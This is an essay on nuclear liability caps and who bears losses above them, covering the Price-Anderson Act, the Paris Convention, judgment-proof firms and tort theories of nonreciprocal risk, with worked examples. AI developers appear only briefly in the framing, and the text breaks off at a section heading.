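# Nuclear liability caps, state underwriting and nonreciprocal risk, with the case of AI developers

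## What a liability cap does, and what makes a risk nonreciprocal

A nuclear liability cap is a legal maximum on what the operator of a reactor, or the nuclear industry as a whole, must pay outsiders after one accident. The United States adopted one in 1957 in the Price-Anderson Act, and most other countries with nuclear power have one too. A family living a few miles from a reactor could lose its home, its income and its health in a severe accident. Nothing the family does could cause comparable harm to the plant or its owner. In the United States, the family's home insurance would not cover the loss either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, states in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that every property and liability policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents, because claims from them fall under the Price-Anderson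 Act. How much the family recovers for its house therefore depends on what the law requires the operator, other companies and the government to pay.

Critics object that the caps make the public bear a risk that it does not impose on anyone in return. Defenders answer that victims benefit, because the same laws make compensation more certain than an ordinary lawsuit would. The dispute now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. One question is whether legislators who capped these companies' liability for a disaster would be admitting that AI exposes the public to the same kind of one-way risk.

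### The ordinary rules and the nuclear exception

Third-party liability is the duty to pay for harm to people who are not owners, workers or customers. The family near the reactor is a third party. It has no contract with the operator and never had the chance to bargain over safety or price.

Ordinary accident law decides such cases by one of two rules. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if he was careless. A driver who kept a proper lookout and drove at a sensible speed owes nothing for an accident he could not have avoided. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm he caused, whether or not he was careless. Courts commonly apply this rule to a company that blasts rock near houses. The choice of rule matters greatly to a family suing after a reactor accident, because under negligence the family would have to prove what went wrong inside a very complicated machine and that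 a careful operator would have prevented it.

Most nuclear countries have separate liability rules for reactor accidents. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on a 1960 treaty that mainly covers western Europe, gives the reasons. The damage could be very large and cross borders, and radiation injuries might not appear for many years. Several firms might share the blame, and victims would struggle to establish which of them was legally responsible. The treaty therefore makes the operator strictly liable, and nobody else is liable. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and victims must claim within a fixed period.

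The rule that nobody else is liable is an example of channelling, which places the whole financial burden of an accident on the operator, whoever was at fault. If a defective valve caused the accident, under ordinary law the family might sue the valve's manufacturer, and an operator that had already paid the family might try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The treaty blocks both suits, with narrow exceptions for individuals who meant to cause the damage and for rights that the operator has reserved by contract. The Nuclear Energy Agency defends channelling on two grounds. First, if every supplier needed its own cover against the same catastrophe, the limited amount insurers will put at risk would be spread over many policies, at extra cost and with no benefit to victims. Second, channelling avoids a long round of suits and countersuits over who was to blame.

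Unlike the rules described so far, which favour the victim, the cap favours the operator. The operator gives up the defence that it was careful, and in return its liability is limited. *Nuclear liability*, the Nuclear Energy Agency's short overview of the conventions, states both purposes: to compensate victims adequately, and to let industry develop the technology without "an uncertain and potentially ruinous liability burden". It also lists Germany, Switzerland and Japan as countries that set no limit on the operator's liability. Strict liability, channelling and compulsory insurance can therefore exist without a cap, so arguments for those three rules don't by themselves justify one.

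A liability cap is easy to confuse with a liability shield or state indemnity. A capped company owes damages up to the limit, whereas a shielded company owes nothing when stated conditions are met. State indemnity is a government's promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on a company. It changes who pays without reducing the victim's claim, as a cap can. One statute can contain both a cap and indemnity, as the original Price-Anderson Act did. According to the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the Act, a nuclear plant's operator bought all the private insurance available, the federal government indemnified it for a further fixed sum, and the two amounts together formed the cap.

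### Companies that could not pay in any case

Even without a cap, a company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, and a bad reactor accident could cause greater losses than that. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court would award for the harm it can cause. The standard analysis is by the legal economist Steven Shavell, whose *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) includes the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

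In the model behind the example, x is the cost of the utility's care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care, counting everyone's costs, minimizes x + p(x)L. But the utility cannot lose more than its assets, y. If it has no insurance and cares only about average outcomes, it will instead minimize x + p(x)y, and it will take much less care if y is far below L.

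Suppose the utility has $100 million in assets and a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that causes $5 billion in damage. The average annual damage is $500,000, but the utility's own average loss is only $10,000 because it can lose no more than its assets. A precaution that costs $50,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident would prevent $250,000 a year in expected damage but save the utility only $5,000. It is well worth having for the neighbours and a waste of money for the company. The same gap distorts the decision whether to build at all, because the company would not pay for most of the possible harm.

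Shavell also finds that the shortfall in care is usually worse under strict liability than under negligence. A careful company pays nothing under a negligence rule, so it has a strong incentive to take care even when its assets are small, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely to have to pay. The nuclear conventions use strict liability, which is better for victims but gives a company short of assets a weaker incentive to be safe.

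A judgment-proof company also has little reason to insure. In Shavell's illustration, an injurer who owns $30,000 faces a possible liability of $100,000. If he buys full cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne, so he may rationally buy less cover or none.

A legal cap affects an operator's incentives in the same way as a shortage of assets, and only the lower of the two limits matters. A cap below what the operator could pay weakens its incentives and reduces what victims can collect from it, while a higher cap does neither. The US Supreme Court relied on this point when it upheld the American cap. It compared the fund that the statute guaranteed with an uncertain claim against a utility or manufacturer "whose resources might well be exhausted at an early stage".

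The comparison between a cap and a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility is fair but incomplete. A legislature can also make insurance compulsory, require a minimum level of assets, extend liability to a parent company or regulate safety directly. Each option has drawbacks. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out firms with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the risk through its premiums, which corrects its decision about whether to build. Whether it also improves care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check that a safety device is in place and set the premium accordingly. But if it cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, a fully insured utility may train them less well than one with its own money at stake.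 Taking less care because someone else will bear some of the loss is called moral hazard, and critics say caps cause it too.

### Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk

The economic account treats harm to the family near the reactor as one cost among many. Another approach focuses on what the operator owes that family in particular, and starts from who imposes risk on whom. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) defines a nonreciprocal risk as one "greater in degree and different in order" (that is, different in kind) from any that the victim imposes on the defendant. An aircraft flying over a house imposes such a risk on the people inside, who do nothing to endanger the aircraft. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other to roughly the same degree, so their risks are reciprocal.

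Ordinary drivers, like the two aircraft, endanger one another about equally, so on Fletcher's view each must put up with the harm that ordinary driving causes. A reckless driver imposes more risk on the others than they impose on him. Keeping a cat or a dog is one of the small risks that neighbours impose on one another, but keeping a wild animal goes beyond those risks.

The family near the reactor is in the same position as the people in the house. Fletcher accepted that society may often need to distribute risk unequally. He thought that people exposed to such a risk were owed compensation if it harmed them, but not that they could have the activity stopped. His idea bears directly on liability caps because they leave the risk in place and limit the compensation. Fletcher's reasons, and the replies from economists of law such as Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, need more discussion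 than a definition allows.

The probability of an accident does not settle whether a risk is nonreciprocal. A reactor may be far less likely to kill a neighbour than the neighbour's own car is, but its operator still imposes a risk that the neighbour does not impose in return. This imbalance would exist even if the plant's liability were uncapped.

Nuclear law draws a similar distinction, but between countries rather than between a plant and its neighbours. The Paris treaty extends its protection to victims in outside states that have no reactors because, the Nuclear Energy Agency explains, such states "do not create any nuclear risks themselves". An outside state that has reactors, and so endangers the treaty countries in turn, must generally offer equivalent benefits to those countries' citizens before its own citizens can claim. States in a linked nuclear convention qualify by a separate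 route. The drafters plainly saw that a risk could run in only one direction and thought this strengthened the victim's claim to protection, but they still limited the money available for compensation.

### Three places where the rest of the loss can fall

When the damage exceeds the operator's share, others bear the excess. If an accident causes damage worth 100 and the operator and its insurer pay 10, the remaining 90 can fall on other operators, taxpayers or uncompensated victims. Most real schemes divide it among them.

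Other operators pay if the law makes them contribute to a common fund, which moves the loss away from the company that caused it but keeps it within the industry. In the United States, every reactor licensee owes a retrospective premium, an insurance payment that falls due only after an accident. The companies will recover the money from their electricity customers as far as markets and regulators allow. Two reactor owners in such a pool are in much the same position as the two aircraft, since either may one day have to help pay for the other's accident.

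Taxpayers pay through state indemnity or a backstop, which is state money available only after private and industry funds are spent. Most live far from the plant, and some never use its power.

Victims bear the residual loss, the part of the damage that exceeds all the money the law sets aside for it. If the other operators in the example pay 40 and the state pays 20, the residual loss is 30, and it falls on people like the family with the ruined house. In 1977 a federal district court held that the American cap placed the cost of nuclear accidents "on only a few citizens", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). The Supreme Court reversed that judgment the following year. The split between victims and taxpayers may also not be settled until after the accident. The NRC notes that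 if the American funds run out, Congress has committed itself to deciding whether further relief is needed. Taxpayers would then bear whatever part of the remaining loss Congress votes to cover, and victims would bear the rest.

Writers on nuclear power often say that a cap "socializes" the risk, which can mean shifting it to other operators, taxpayers or unpaid victims. The difference matters because a reform can help one group and do nothing for another. In 1975 Congress required reactor owners to contribute after an accident but left the overall ceiling unchanged. The US Supreme Court observed that this reduced the federal government's share. Taxpayers were better off and reactor owners were worse off, but families with losses above the ceiling were no better protected. An estimate of the public subsidy would have shown the gain to taxpayers but not the lack of change for those families.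 Later evidence therefore needs to be sorted by which group bears the loss.

Each kind of evidence can answer only part of the question. Arguments about fairness can establish what the operator owes to people exposed to a one-way risk, but not how large the risk is. The text of a statute shows who legally must pay, while the record of Congress and the courts shows what reasons people gave for the limit at the time, whether or not those reasons were good. Comparison between countries can test the claim that no private company would run a reactor without a cap, though countries differ in much besides their liability law. Economic studies estimate the monetary value of the protection, but the estimates depend on accident probabilities that nobody can observe directly because accidents are so rare. Actual accidents show who ultimately paid, but there have been very few of them. For AI, the insurance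 market shows what insurers will now cover and the bills of 2025 and 2026 show what limits legislators have considered, but neither can show how such a limit would hold up after a catastrophe.

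## Arguments from fairness: what people exposed to a one-way risk are owed

A reactor can do the public far more good than harm and still ruin the family living beside it. A court that weighs total benefit against total harm may leave the family to bear the loss. Fletcher argued in 1972 that people in the family's position have a claim to payment even if the plant was worth building and nobody was careless. If he was right, they are still owed compensation for losses above a liability cap, and someone else must pay it if the operator does not.

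### Two ways of deciding who pays

Fletcher described two rival paradigms for deciding accident cases. Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a judge compares the costs and benefits of a risk for the whole community. The defendant pays if the costs are greater. Otherwise, the risk was reasonable and the victim recovers nothing. Judges who reason this way use liability to encourage some activities and discourage others.

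Under the paradigm of reciprocity, the judge looks only at the two parties and ignores the value of the activity to everyone else. Victims have a right to compensation if their injuries came from a nonreciprocal risk. The judge then decides separately whether the defendant should have to pay, since he may have an excuse, such as having acted at gunpoint. The paradigm of reasonableness combines these two questions into a single test of whether the risk was reasonable. If it was, the victim has no right to compensation in the first place.

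The two approaches often agree. Neither makes one careful driver pay another after a collision, because ordinary driving is useful and drivers expose each other to similar risks. They disagree when a useful activity endangers outsiders. Fletcher's examples include air pollution, oil spills and sonic booms. He does not mention nuclear power in the article or its 132 notes, so applying his theory to a reactor extends it slightly.

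Fletcher thought reciprocity was the older approach and that American courts began to abandon it with *Brown v. Kendall*, a Massachusetts case of 1850. A man trying to separate two fighting dogs with a stick had hit a bystander in the eye. Traditionally, the bystander had to prove only that the blow had injured him, and the man with the stick had to prove an excuse. The court instead required the bystander to prove a lack of ordinary care. Later judges extended this reasoning to businesses that knowingly ran risks. A streetcar company whose cars sometimes left the rails could argue that better rails would raise fares too much. Fletcher asked why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims. Critics of nuclear caps could ask the same about electricity customers.

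In a short retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) considered this history his main contribution, although most people cited the article for its theory of liability. He noted that Calabresi and Posner, in their replies, questioned whether reciprocity was a coherent idea and whether any sound principle lay behind it. Later critics who were not economists have pressed both points.

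### A flooded mine and a damaged dock

Fletcher built his theory on two cases in which the defendant had acted lawfully but still had to pay. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, water from a reservoir that a landowner had built broke through into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. (The Fletcher in the title was the neighbour.) The engineers and contractors had been careless, and the landowner lost even though the law did not hold him responsible for the carelessness of independent contractors. One judge reasoned that he had brought onto his land something likely to cause harm if it escaped, and another called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of land.

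Neither reason satisfied Fletcher, who pointed out that the water in an ordinary pipe may also do mischief if it escapes. In his view, the reservoir owner had to pay because he exposed the miners to a danger foreign to their way of life, which they did not impose on him. If he had built in textile country, among other mills and reservoirs, every owner would have put the others at risk of flooding. Strict liability would then only have replaced each owner's risk of being flooded with the risk of having to pay for flooding someone else.

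The second case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, came before the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1910. A captain had kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably but made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. On Fletcher's view, if two ships had been tied to the same buoy, neither owner would have owed anything, because each ship would have endangered the other.

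*Vincent* shows most clearly why a risk can be reasonable and still call for full compensation, because whether the captain should have stayed was a separate question from who should pay for the dock. Likewise, a government may be right to license a reactor but wrong to leave the neighbours to bear their own losses. Take the utility described earlier, whose possible $5 billion accident amounts to an average of $500,000 in damage a year. If its electricity is worth $50 million a year more than it costs to produce, the plant is well worth running. Under a pure cost-benefit test, the neighbours would recover nothing after a blameless accident, whereas Fletcher's view is that they should be able to recover their losses even though the plant should run.

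The comparison with *Vincent* is imperfect. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, observed that the shipowner saved his ship by the same act that damaged the dock, while an airline gains nothing when its aircraft crashes onto a house. A reactor owner also gains nothing from a meltdown but profits from the years of operation before it, so an argument that the owner is enriching itself at the neighbours' expense has to rely on those profits.

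Fletcher drew a principle from the two cases, modelled on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, and compensation substitutes for the security that some people have to give up. He compared leaving these people uncompensated to punishing a morally innocent person to deter others, which sacrifices an individual for the general good. Damages avoid this sacrifice by "taxing, but not prohibiting" the useful activity.

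Equality can also be restored without payment. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler had exploded onto a neighbour's land, and a New York court reasoned that the neighbour was already compensated, in a sense, by his freedom to run similar risks himself. That may be fair between two mill owners, but a household gains nothing from the freedom to build a nuclear reactor.

### Applying the theory to a cap

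Strict liability for nuclear accidents gives the neighbours what Fletcher's theory requires, because they can recover their losses without proving carelessness. A cap denies them compensation above the limit. Suppose the $5 billion accident harms 100,000 nearby households equally, and each loses $50,000. If the law caps total payments at $1 billion, each household receives $10,000 and bears the other $40,000. The same nonreciprocal risk caused the whole loss, so each household's claim to the $40,000 is as strong as its claim to the $10,000.

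The operator might claim an excuse. Fletcher recognized two, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. His example of compulsion was a New York taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape an armed man, endangering a crowd. He read a Utah case as an example of ignorance because nobody could have expected a company's blasting to frighten mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. Reactor operators, like blasting companies, choose their business and know its characteristic dangers, so they could rarely use either excuse. Unlike an excuse, a cap depends on the size of the loss and not on the defendant's circumstances, so it can protect a careless operator as well as an unlucky one.

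Victims of a nonreciprocal risk would keep their right even if the person who endangered them was excused from paying. Fletcher suggested that they might then have priority in a social insurance scheme. He took the same approach to the objection that full liability might be too heavy a burden for a business. In a footnote, he wrote that if paying would have undesirable economic effects on the defendant, the just solution was to subsidize the defendant or set up a public compensation scheme rather than deny compensation.

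That footnote distinguishes a limit on what the operator pays from a limit on what the victims receive, though a cap can combine the two. On Fletcher's reasoning, a legislature could cap the operator's liability at $1 billion and have the state pay the other $4 billion, but it could not justly leave the households to bear that $4 billion. If a bankrupt utility could not have paid them anyway, the same reasoning implies only that the money would have to come from elsewhere. Even if a capped scheme pays victims more than an ordinary lawsuit would, as its defenders argue, it may still pay them less than they have a right to.

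### Making those who profit bear the cost

Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, gave a different reason for compensation: those who profit from a risky activity should bear the cost of its accidents. He thought this often matters more than whether the risk was reciprocal.

In 1963 a drunken Coast Guard seaman named Lane, returning from shore leave to his ship in a Brooklyn dry dock, turned some wheels that controlled the dock's flooding tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. The dock's owner sued the government as Lane's employer, and a trial judge found for the owner on economic grounds. On appeal, Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, because the dock's owner could more easily have fitted locks to the valves. He upheld the award because he thought it fair that an enterprise should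 answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. The government would not have been liable if Lane had caused a street accident on his way back, because that risk was no different from those of ordinary community life.

Keating concluded that an enterprise that is right to run a risk can still be wrong to refuse to pay for the resulting harm, if it can spread the cost among the people who benefit. He thought Fletcher's test suited a world of isolated accidents, in which the whole loss had to fall on either the injurer or the victim, whereas a large industry can divide the loss into small shares. Fletcher had rejected loss-spreading as a ground for liability because it made liability depend on the defendant's wealth and status rather than conduct. Keating answered that his own principle does depend on conduct, since the enterprise's activity caused the harm. He also noted that the libertarian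 philosopher Robert Nozick had favoured charging the cost of airport noise to airports, airlines and ultimately passengers, so the idea appeals even to people hostile to redistribution.

An industry pool like the American one partly satisfies this principle, because the money comes from companies that sell nuclear power and, indirectly, from their customers. But the law fixes the pool's size, while Keating's principle covers the full costs of an accident. A $3 billion pool would leave $2 billion of the $5 billion loss unpaid. Channelling also frees the companies that design and supply reactors from liability, although they profit from the plants too. Suppliers may pay indirectly if operators demand lower prices for carrying all the liability, but a cap reduces that liability, and with it the discount they could demand. Retrospective premiums also fall on those who own reactors and buy power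 after the accident, while the customers who used the power beforehand may have paid too little for it.

If taxpayers cover everything above the pool, the neighbours are fully compensated, which meets Fletcher's requirement. But the scheme fails Keating's, because it is unfair to the taxpayers who help fund it but neither own reactors nor use their electricity.

### Is the wrong in the risk or in the harm?

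Hurd calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship, but she judges its theory "descriptively implausible, normatively unattractive, and ultimately conceptually incoherent".

Hurd's descriptive objection is that Fletcher's theory does not explain why courts award damages only to people who have suffered harm. If the defendant's wrong is taking more than an equal share of security, it is complete as soon as the risk begins, whether or not an accident follows. The logical remedy would be a tax on everyone who imposes nonreciprocal risks, paid to the people they endanger. Hurd thinks Fletcher included the harm requirement merely to fit the law. She adds that a risk tax would be unworkable, since officials would have to add up the risks each neighbour imposes on every other, from keeping a pit bull to owning a pond that might flood.

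In the reactor example, what households are owed depends on whether the wrong is the risk or the unpaid harm. Under the $1 billion cap, the unpaid loss is $4 billion and the yearly chance of an accident is one in 10,000, so the average unpaid loss is $400,000 a year, or $4 for each nearby household. The operator could put the wrong right by paying each household $4 a year if the wrong is the risk, but if it is the unpaid harm, each household is owed $40,000 after an accident. The yearly $4 would be adequate if a household could use it to buy insurance for the missing $40,000, but American home insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

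Hurd's moral objection is that a risk which never materializes wrongs nobody. Someone who walks under a hanging safe that does not fall, and never learns of it, has lost nothing. This is a serious objection to the idea that unequal risk is itself a wrong, but it does less to defend a cap, because the people whose compensation a cap reduces have already been harmed. Still, Hurd would reserve damages for unjustified harm, and the operator of a lawful, careful plant could say that the harm it caused was justified. Keating's argument is the better reply to that operator, because Keating objects only to leaving the harm uncompensated and does not need to show that imposing the risk was wrong.

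The charge of incoherence concerns how to compare risks. Hurd imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that pounces from high places, and another who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both create "risks from above", as do golfers and pigeon-keepers. The risks look reciprocal under that description but nonreciprocal under a narrower one, and she sees no principled way to choose between the descriptions. Fletcher had admitted the difficulty when he asked whether the risk of driving a car offsets the risk of riding a bicycle, and he accepted that the answer was a matter of judgment and metaphor.

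This objection is much weaker for a reactor than for pets and sports. Whether the category is radiation, property damage or bodily injury, it is hard to think of anything a household does that threatens the plant or its owner on a comparable scale. The operator's best argument concerns degree. If degree means probability multiplied by harm, the reactor in the example imposes an average loss of only $5 a year on each household before any compensation. The operator could argue that the household imposes at least as much risk on the plant's staff and vehicles by driving past the gate. If degree means the worst that could happen, the reactor's risk is plainly greater. Fletcher did not say which he meant. Friendly's test avoids the problem because it depends on whether an activity creates risks different from those of ordinary community life, and the risk of a radiation release clearly is different.

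Hurd also concedes that the theory explains a court decision that other theories do not. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a court in Washington State held a medical provider liable for reducing a patient's chance of survival, although he would probably have died anyway. Hurd thinks the best explanation is that the provider had to pay for the risk it imposed, and she regards this as a reason to doubt the decision. People who develop cancer years after exposure to radiation could face a similar problem of proof, because the cancer may have had another cause. Under a theory based on risk, they would have a claim even if they could not prove that radiation caused the cancer.

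### Avoidable risks and the neighbours' electricity

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, found no compelling moral reason why reciprocity should matter. He argued that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefited from the risky activity.

In the reactor case both considerations mostly favour the neighbours. The operator chooses the site, the design and the staff's training. A household can only move away, which is expensive and does not make the plant safer. Its claim is weaker if it moved in after the plant opened and paid less for the house because of the danger. That might justify treating newcomers differently from earlier residents, but a general cap applies to both. The owners and customers also receive most of the benefit. Slavny's rejection of nonreciprocity therefore does little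 to support caps.

Slavny's later book, *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023), supports compensation more directly. Fornaroli's review, *Making Up for What?*, describes its "Benefit Principle", under which people share the cost of accidents in proportion to what they gain from the activity. The book also discusses conduct that is permissible only if any victims are compensated. If running a reactor is such conduct, a cap that leaves victims unpaid makes it impermissible. The book distinguishes harms that compensation can erase from those it can only counterbalance, and a contaminated house is closer to the first kind than a fatal cancer is. Fornaroli wonders why the book does not add a principle that the party most able to pay should do so. In a nuclear disaster, that party would usually be the state.

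Defenders of caps can turn the Benefit Principle around. The neighbours use the plant's electricity too, so perhaps they should bear some of its accident costs. This is a fair point, and a comparison with distant customers shows how far it goes. Suppose the plant serves a million households, all of which use the same amount of power at the same price, and that the 100,000 near the plant are among them. After the accident, $4 billion remains unpaid. Here is how it would fall on each household:

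| | Under the cap | If all customers shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Household near the plant | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Distant household | $0 | $4,000 |

The nearby and distant households receive the same benefit, so the benefit cannot justify the nearby household losing $40,000 while the distant one loses nothing. It would justify charging the nearby household at most $4,000.

A plant may also bring its neighbours jobs and local tax revenue, which distant customers do not receive. Those benefits count, but neighbours don't share them in proportion to the risk they bear. An engineer at the plant earns a salary, while a retired person in the next street may gain very little, yet both could lose their homes in the same accident.

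The defence is more persuasive if it considers only the position before an accident. The unpaid part of the risk costs each nearby household an average of $4 a year, and almost any benefit from the plant is worth more than that, so everyone would seem to come out ahead. But if the risk is that small, it should also be cheap to cover. Spread over a million customers, the average unpaid loss is 40 cents each a year. Insurers would charge more than the average for a rare catastrophe, and might refuse to cover all of it. That may be a reason for the state to back the insurers, but it does not explain why part of the neighbours' losses should be left uncovered.

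It is also doubtful that benefits simply cancel out harms. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, discusses a later argument of Keating's that death, disability and disease take away basic powers that people need whatever their plans, while the value of a benefit depends much more on what a person wants to do. On this view, cheap electricity is poor compensation for a serious illness. The argument is less persuasive for lost property such as a holiday cottage. Slavny notes that some theories concerned only with good and bad outcomes can accept parts of Keating's argument, so one can refuse to offset illness against cheap power without adopting his whole account. Slavny also agrees with him that strict liability has a place, that the distribution of costs matters and that compensation schemes can extend the purposes of accident law. The two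 disagree about parts of the moral theory, but neither position gives much support to leaving injured neighbours uncompensated.

These arguments cannot show how much a particular cap leaves unpaid, or who bears the loss. A $1 billion cap does not reduce what victims of a $200 million accident receive, but it removes most of what victims of a $5 billion accident are due. Fletcher's theory supports the neighbours' complaint only if nobody else makes up the difference, which depends first on how much money the statute provides and whom it requires to contribute.

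## The statute: who pays for a reactor accident in the United States

The $5 billion accident in the earlier examples would fall below the American cap. The Price-Anderson Act currently makes about $16.3 billion available after one accident at a large reactor, so the neighbours could recover their losses in full. The plant's insurer pays first, and then the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute.

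### The plant's insurance and the industry pool

The Act's current text in the U.S. Code requires every reactor of 100 megawatts or more to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell at a reasonable cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised the amount from $450 million to $500 million. This amount applies to each site, so a site with three reactors has no more cover than a site with one. A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of this insurance. According to the Commission, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

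Dobbins (2019), in *Promise, Peril, and Procedure*, a critical law-review study of the Act, doubts that the $500 million insurers offer shows how much nuclear risk the market can insure. Insurers are selling to companies whose liability the law already limits, and without the cap they might offer a different amount at a different price.

If claims exceed the site's insurance, the owner of each large reactor owes a retrospective premium of up to $158.0 million. If claims exceed the whole fund, a surcharge of up to 5% raises the maximum to $165.9 million. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counted 95 reactors in the pool and put the total, including the $500 million of insurance, at about $16.3 billion. In the $5 billion accident, each reactor's owner would owe about $47 million.

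The pool still has 95 reactors, made up of 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1 in California, which no longer runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counted 94 licensed reactors in August 2026 and reported no new plans for closures. Owners hope to restart three closed reactors within four years, which would add about $0.5 billion to the fund. The NRC must adjust the retrospective premium for inflation at least once every five years.

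The cap therefore depends on the number of reactors in the pool. When Dobbins wrote, there were 102. At today's rates, the seven that have since left would have contributed almost $1.2 billion. When a reactor closes, less money is available to people living near the others, although an accident there could do just as much damage as before.

The money would also arrive slowly. No reactor owes more than $24.7 million of its retrospective premium in any year, so 95 reactors would provide at most about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full premium would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service notes that this protects reactor owners from a sudden burden but could delay payments to the public. To cover the gap, the NRC must ask Congress for money or, if Congress has authorized it, borrow from the Treasury. The industry then repays the advance with interest.

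Taxpayers also bear some risk that a reactor owner will default. The NRC may guarantee a premium that an owner fails to pay, and in return it may take a claim on the plant and its revenues. It may also let a company with several reactors postpone part of a year's payment, with interest, if paying the full amount would cause undue hardship.

### What a family would have to prove

Suppose again that a defective valve caused the accident. The American Act, unlike the Paris treaty, lets the family sue the valve's manufacturer, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay whatever the manufacturer owes. Lawyers call this economic channelling because it shifts the payment but leaves the manufacturer legally liable.

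In a very large accident, economic channelling also limits whom victims can pursue, because the cap applies to the combined liability of everyone the scheme covers. Once the fund is empty, the family cannot collect the rest of its loss from the operator or from a wealthy manufacturer.

The Act guarantees a form of strict liability only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which broadly means an accident with a severe release of radiation. The operator must then give up most of its legal defences. It cannot argue that it was careful, that the claimant was careless or that a public body is immune from suit. Nor can it argue that the claim came too late if the claimant sued within three years of when they knew, or reasonably could have known, of the injury and its cause. Until 1988, claimants also had to sue within 20 years of the accident. Congress removed that deadline, so a person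 who first learns of a cancer after 25 years can still sue.

The family must still prove that the accident caused its loss, and the operator can object if the family did not take reasonable steps to limit the damage. After a less serious release, state law determines whether the family must also prove carelessness. The NRC, which licensed the plant, decides whether an accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and so whether neighbours are excused from proving fault. Dobbins points out that courts cannot review this decision.

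The federal district court for the area of the accident can hear all the claims, and the operator or the NRC can have any state-court suit moved there. If the claims may exceed the cap, insurers and the pool can pay out no more than 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court must then adopt a plan that divides the money between injuries and property damage and takes into account illnesses that have not yet appeared. Without such a plan, owners of contaminated houses could use up the fund before doctors diagnosed the first cancers. The court may also approve legal costs, which come out of the same fund.

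Dobbins objects that the Act combines so many of these procedures for one industry, though he accepts that none is wholly unprecedented. He argues that courts should examine the combination more strictly than they would examine each rule separately.

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, are a partial exception to this protection. The Act forbids them only if the federal government must pay on the defendant's behalf under an indemnity agreement. For reactors licensed by the NRC, the government provides indemnity only where it requires less than $560 million of financial protection. Large reactors must have far more than that, so their operators have no federal indemnity and no statutory protection from punitive damages. (The Congressional Research Service's briefing describes the NRC as indemnifying operators above the cap, but for large reactors the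 Act provides a limit on liability, not an indemnity.)

This exception probably matters little in a very large accident. The cap covers "any legal liability" arising from the accident, a phrase that ordinarily includes punitive damages. Once claims exceed the cap, punitive damages for one victim would leave less money for the others without costing the operator more.

### A $100 billion accident

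Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage outside the plant. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster above $90 billion, so the figure is not fanciful. If the accident counts as a single incident, the law divides the loss as follows:

| Source of payment | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
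| Retrospective premium for the reactor at fault | $0.166 billion | 0.17% |
| Retrospective premiums for the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | 15.6% |
| No assigned payer | $83.7 billion | 83.7% |

After a reactor accident, every owner owes the same retrospective premium per reactor, even if one owner's carelessness caused the accident. A company with ten reactors would owe about $1.7 billion, whether the accident happened at one of its own plants or at a competitor's.

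The operator would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, which gives it a strong reason to prevent a meltdown. But the cap weakens its reason to limit damage outside the plant, because its retrospective premium is the same for a $20 billion loss as for a $100 billion one. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance, but that covers on-site work and does not compensate the neighbours.

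Reactor owners and their insurers would therefore pay about $16.3 billion, and electricity customers would pay part of that through their bills. Taxpayers might lend money to the pool or cover an owner's default, but the Act does not assign them any of the remaining $83.7 billion. Victims would bear that loss unless Congress acted. An international convention would add only about $57 million, according to the NRC.

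If the court divided the fund in proportion to losses, a family whose $400,000 house was ruined would receive about $65,000 and lose the other $335,000. Without an advance from the government, the site's insurance and the first year's premiums together would cover less than 3% of the total damage.

The liability limit would be higher if the law treated the disaster as several incidents. Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at one American site would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release would trigger a separate round of retrospective premiums. Every reactor in the pool could then owe almost $500 million, and $52.2 billion of the $100 billion would still have no assigned payer.

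### Congress's duty to review a larger loss

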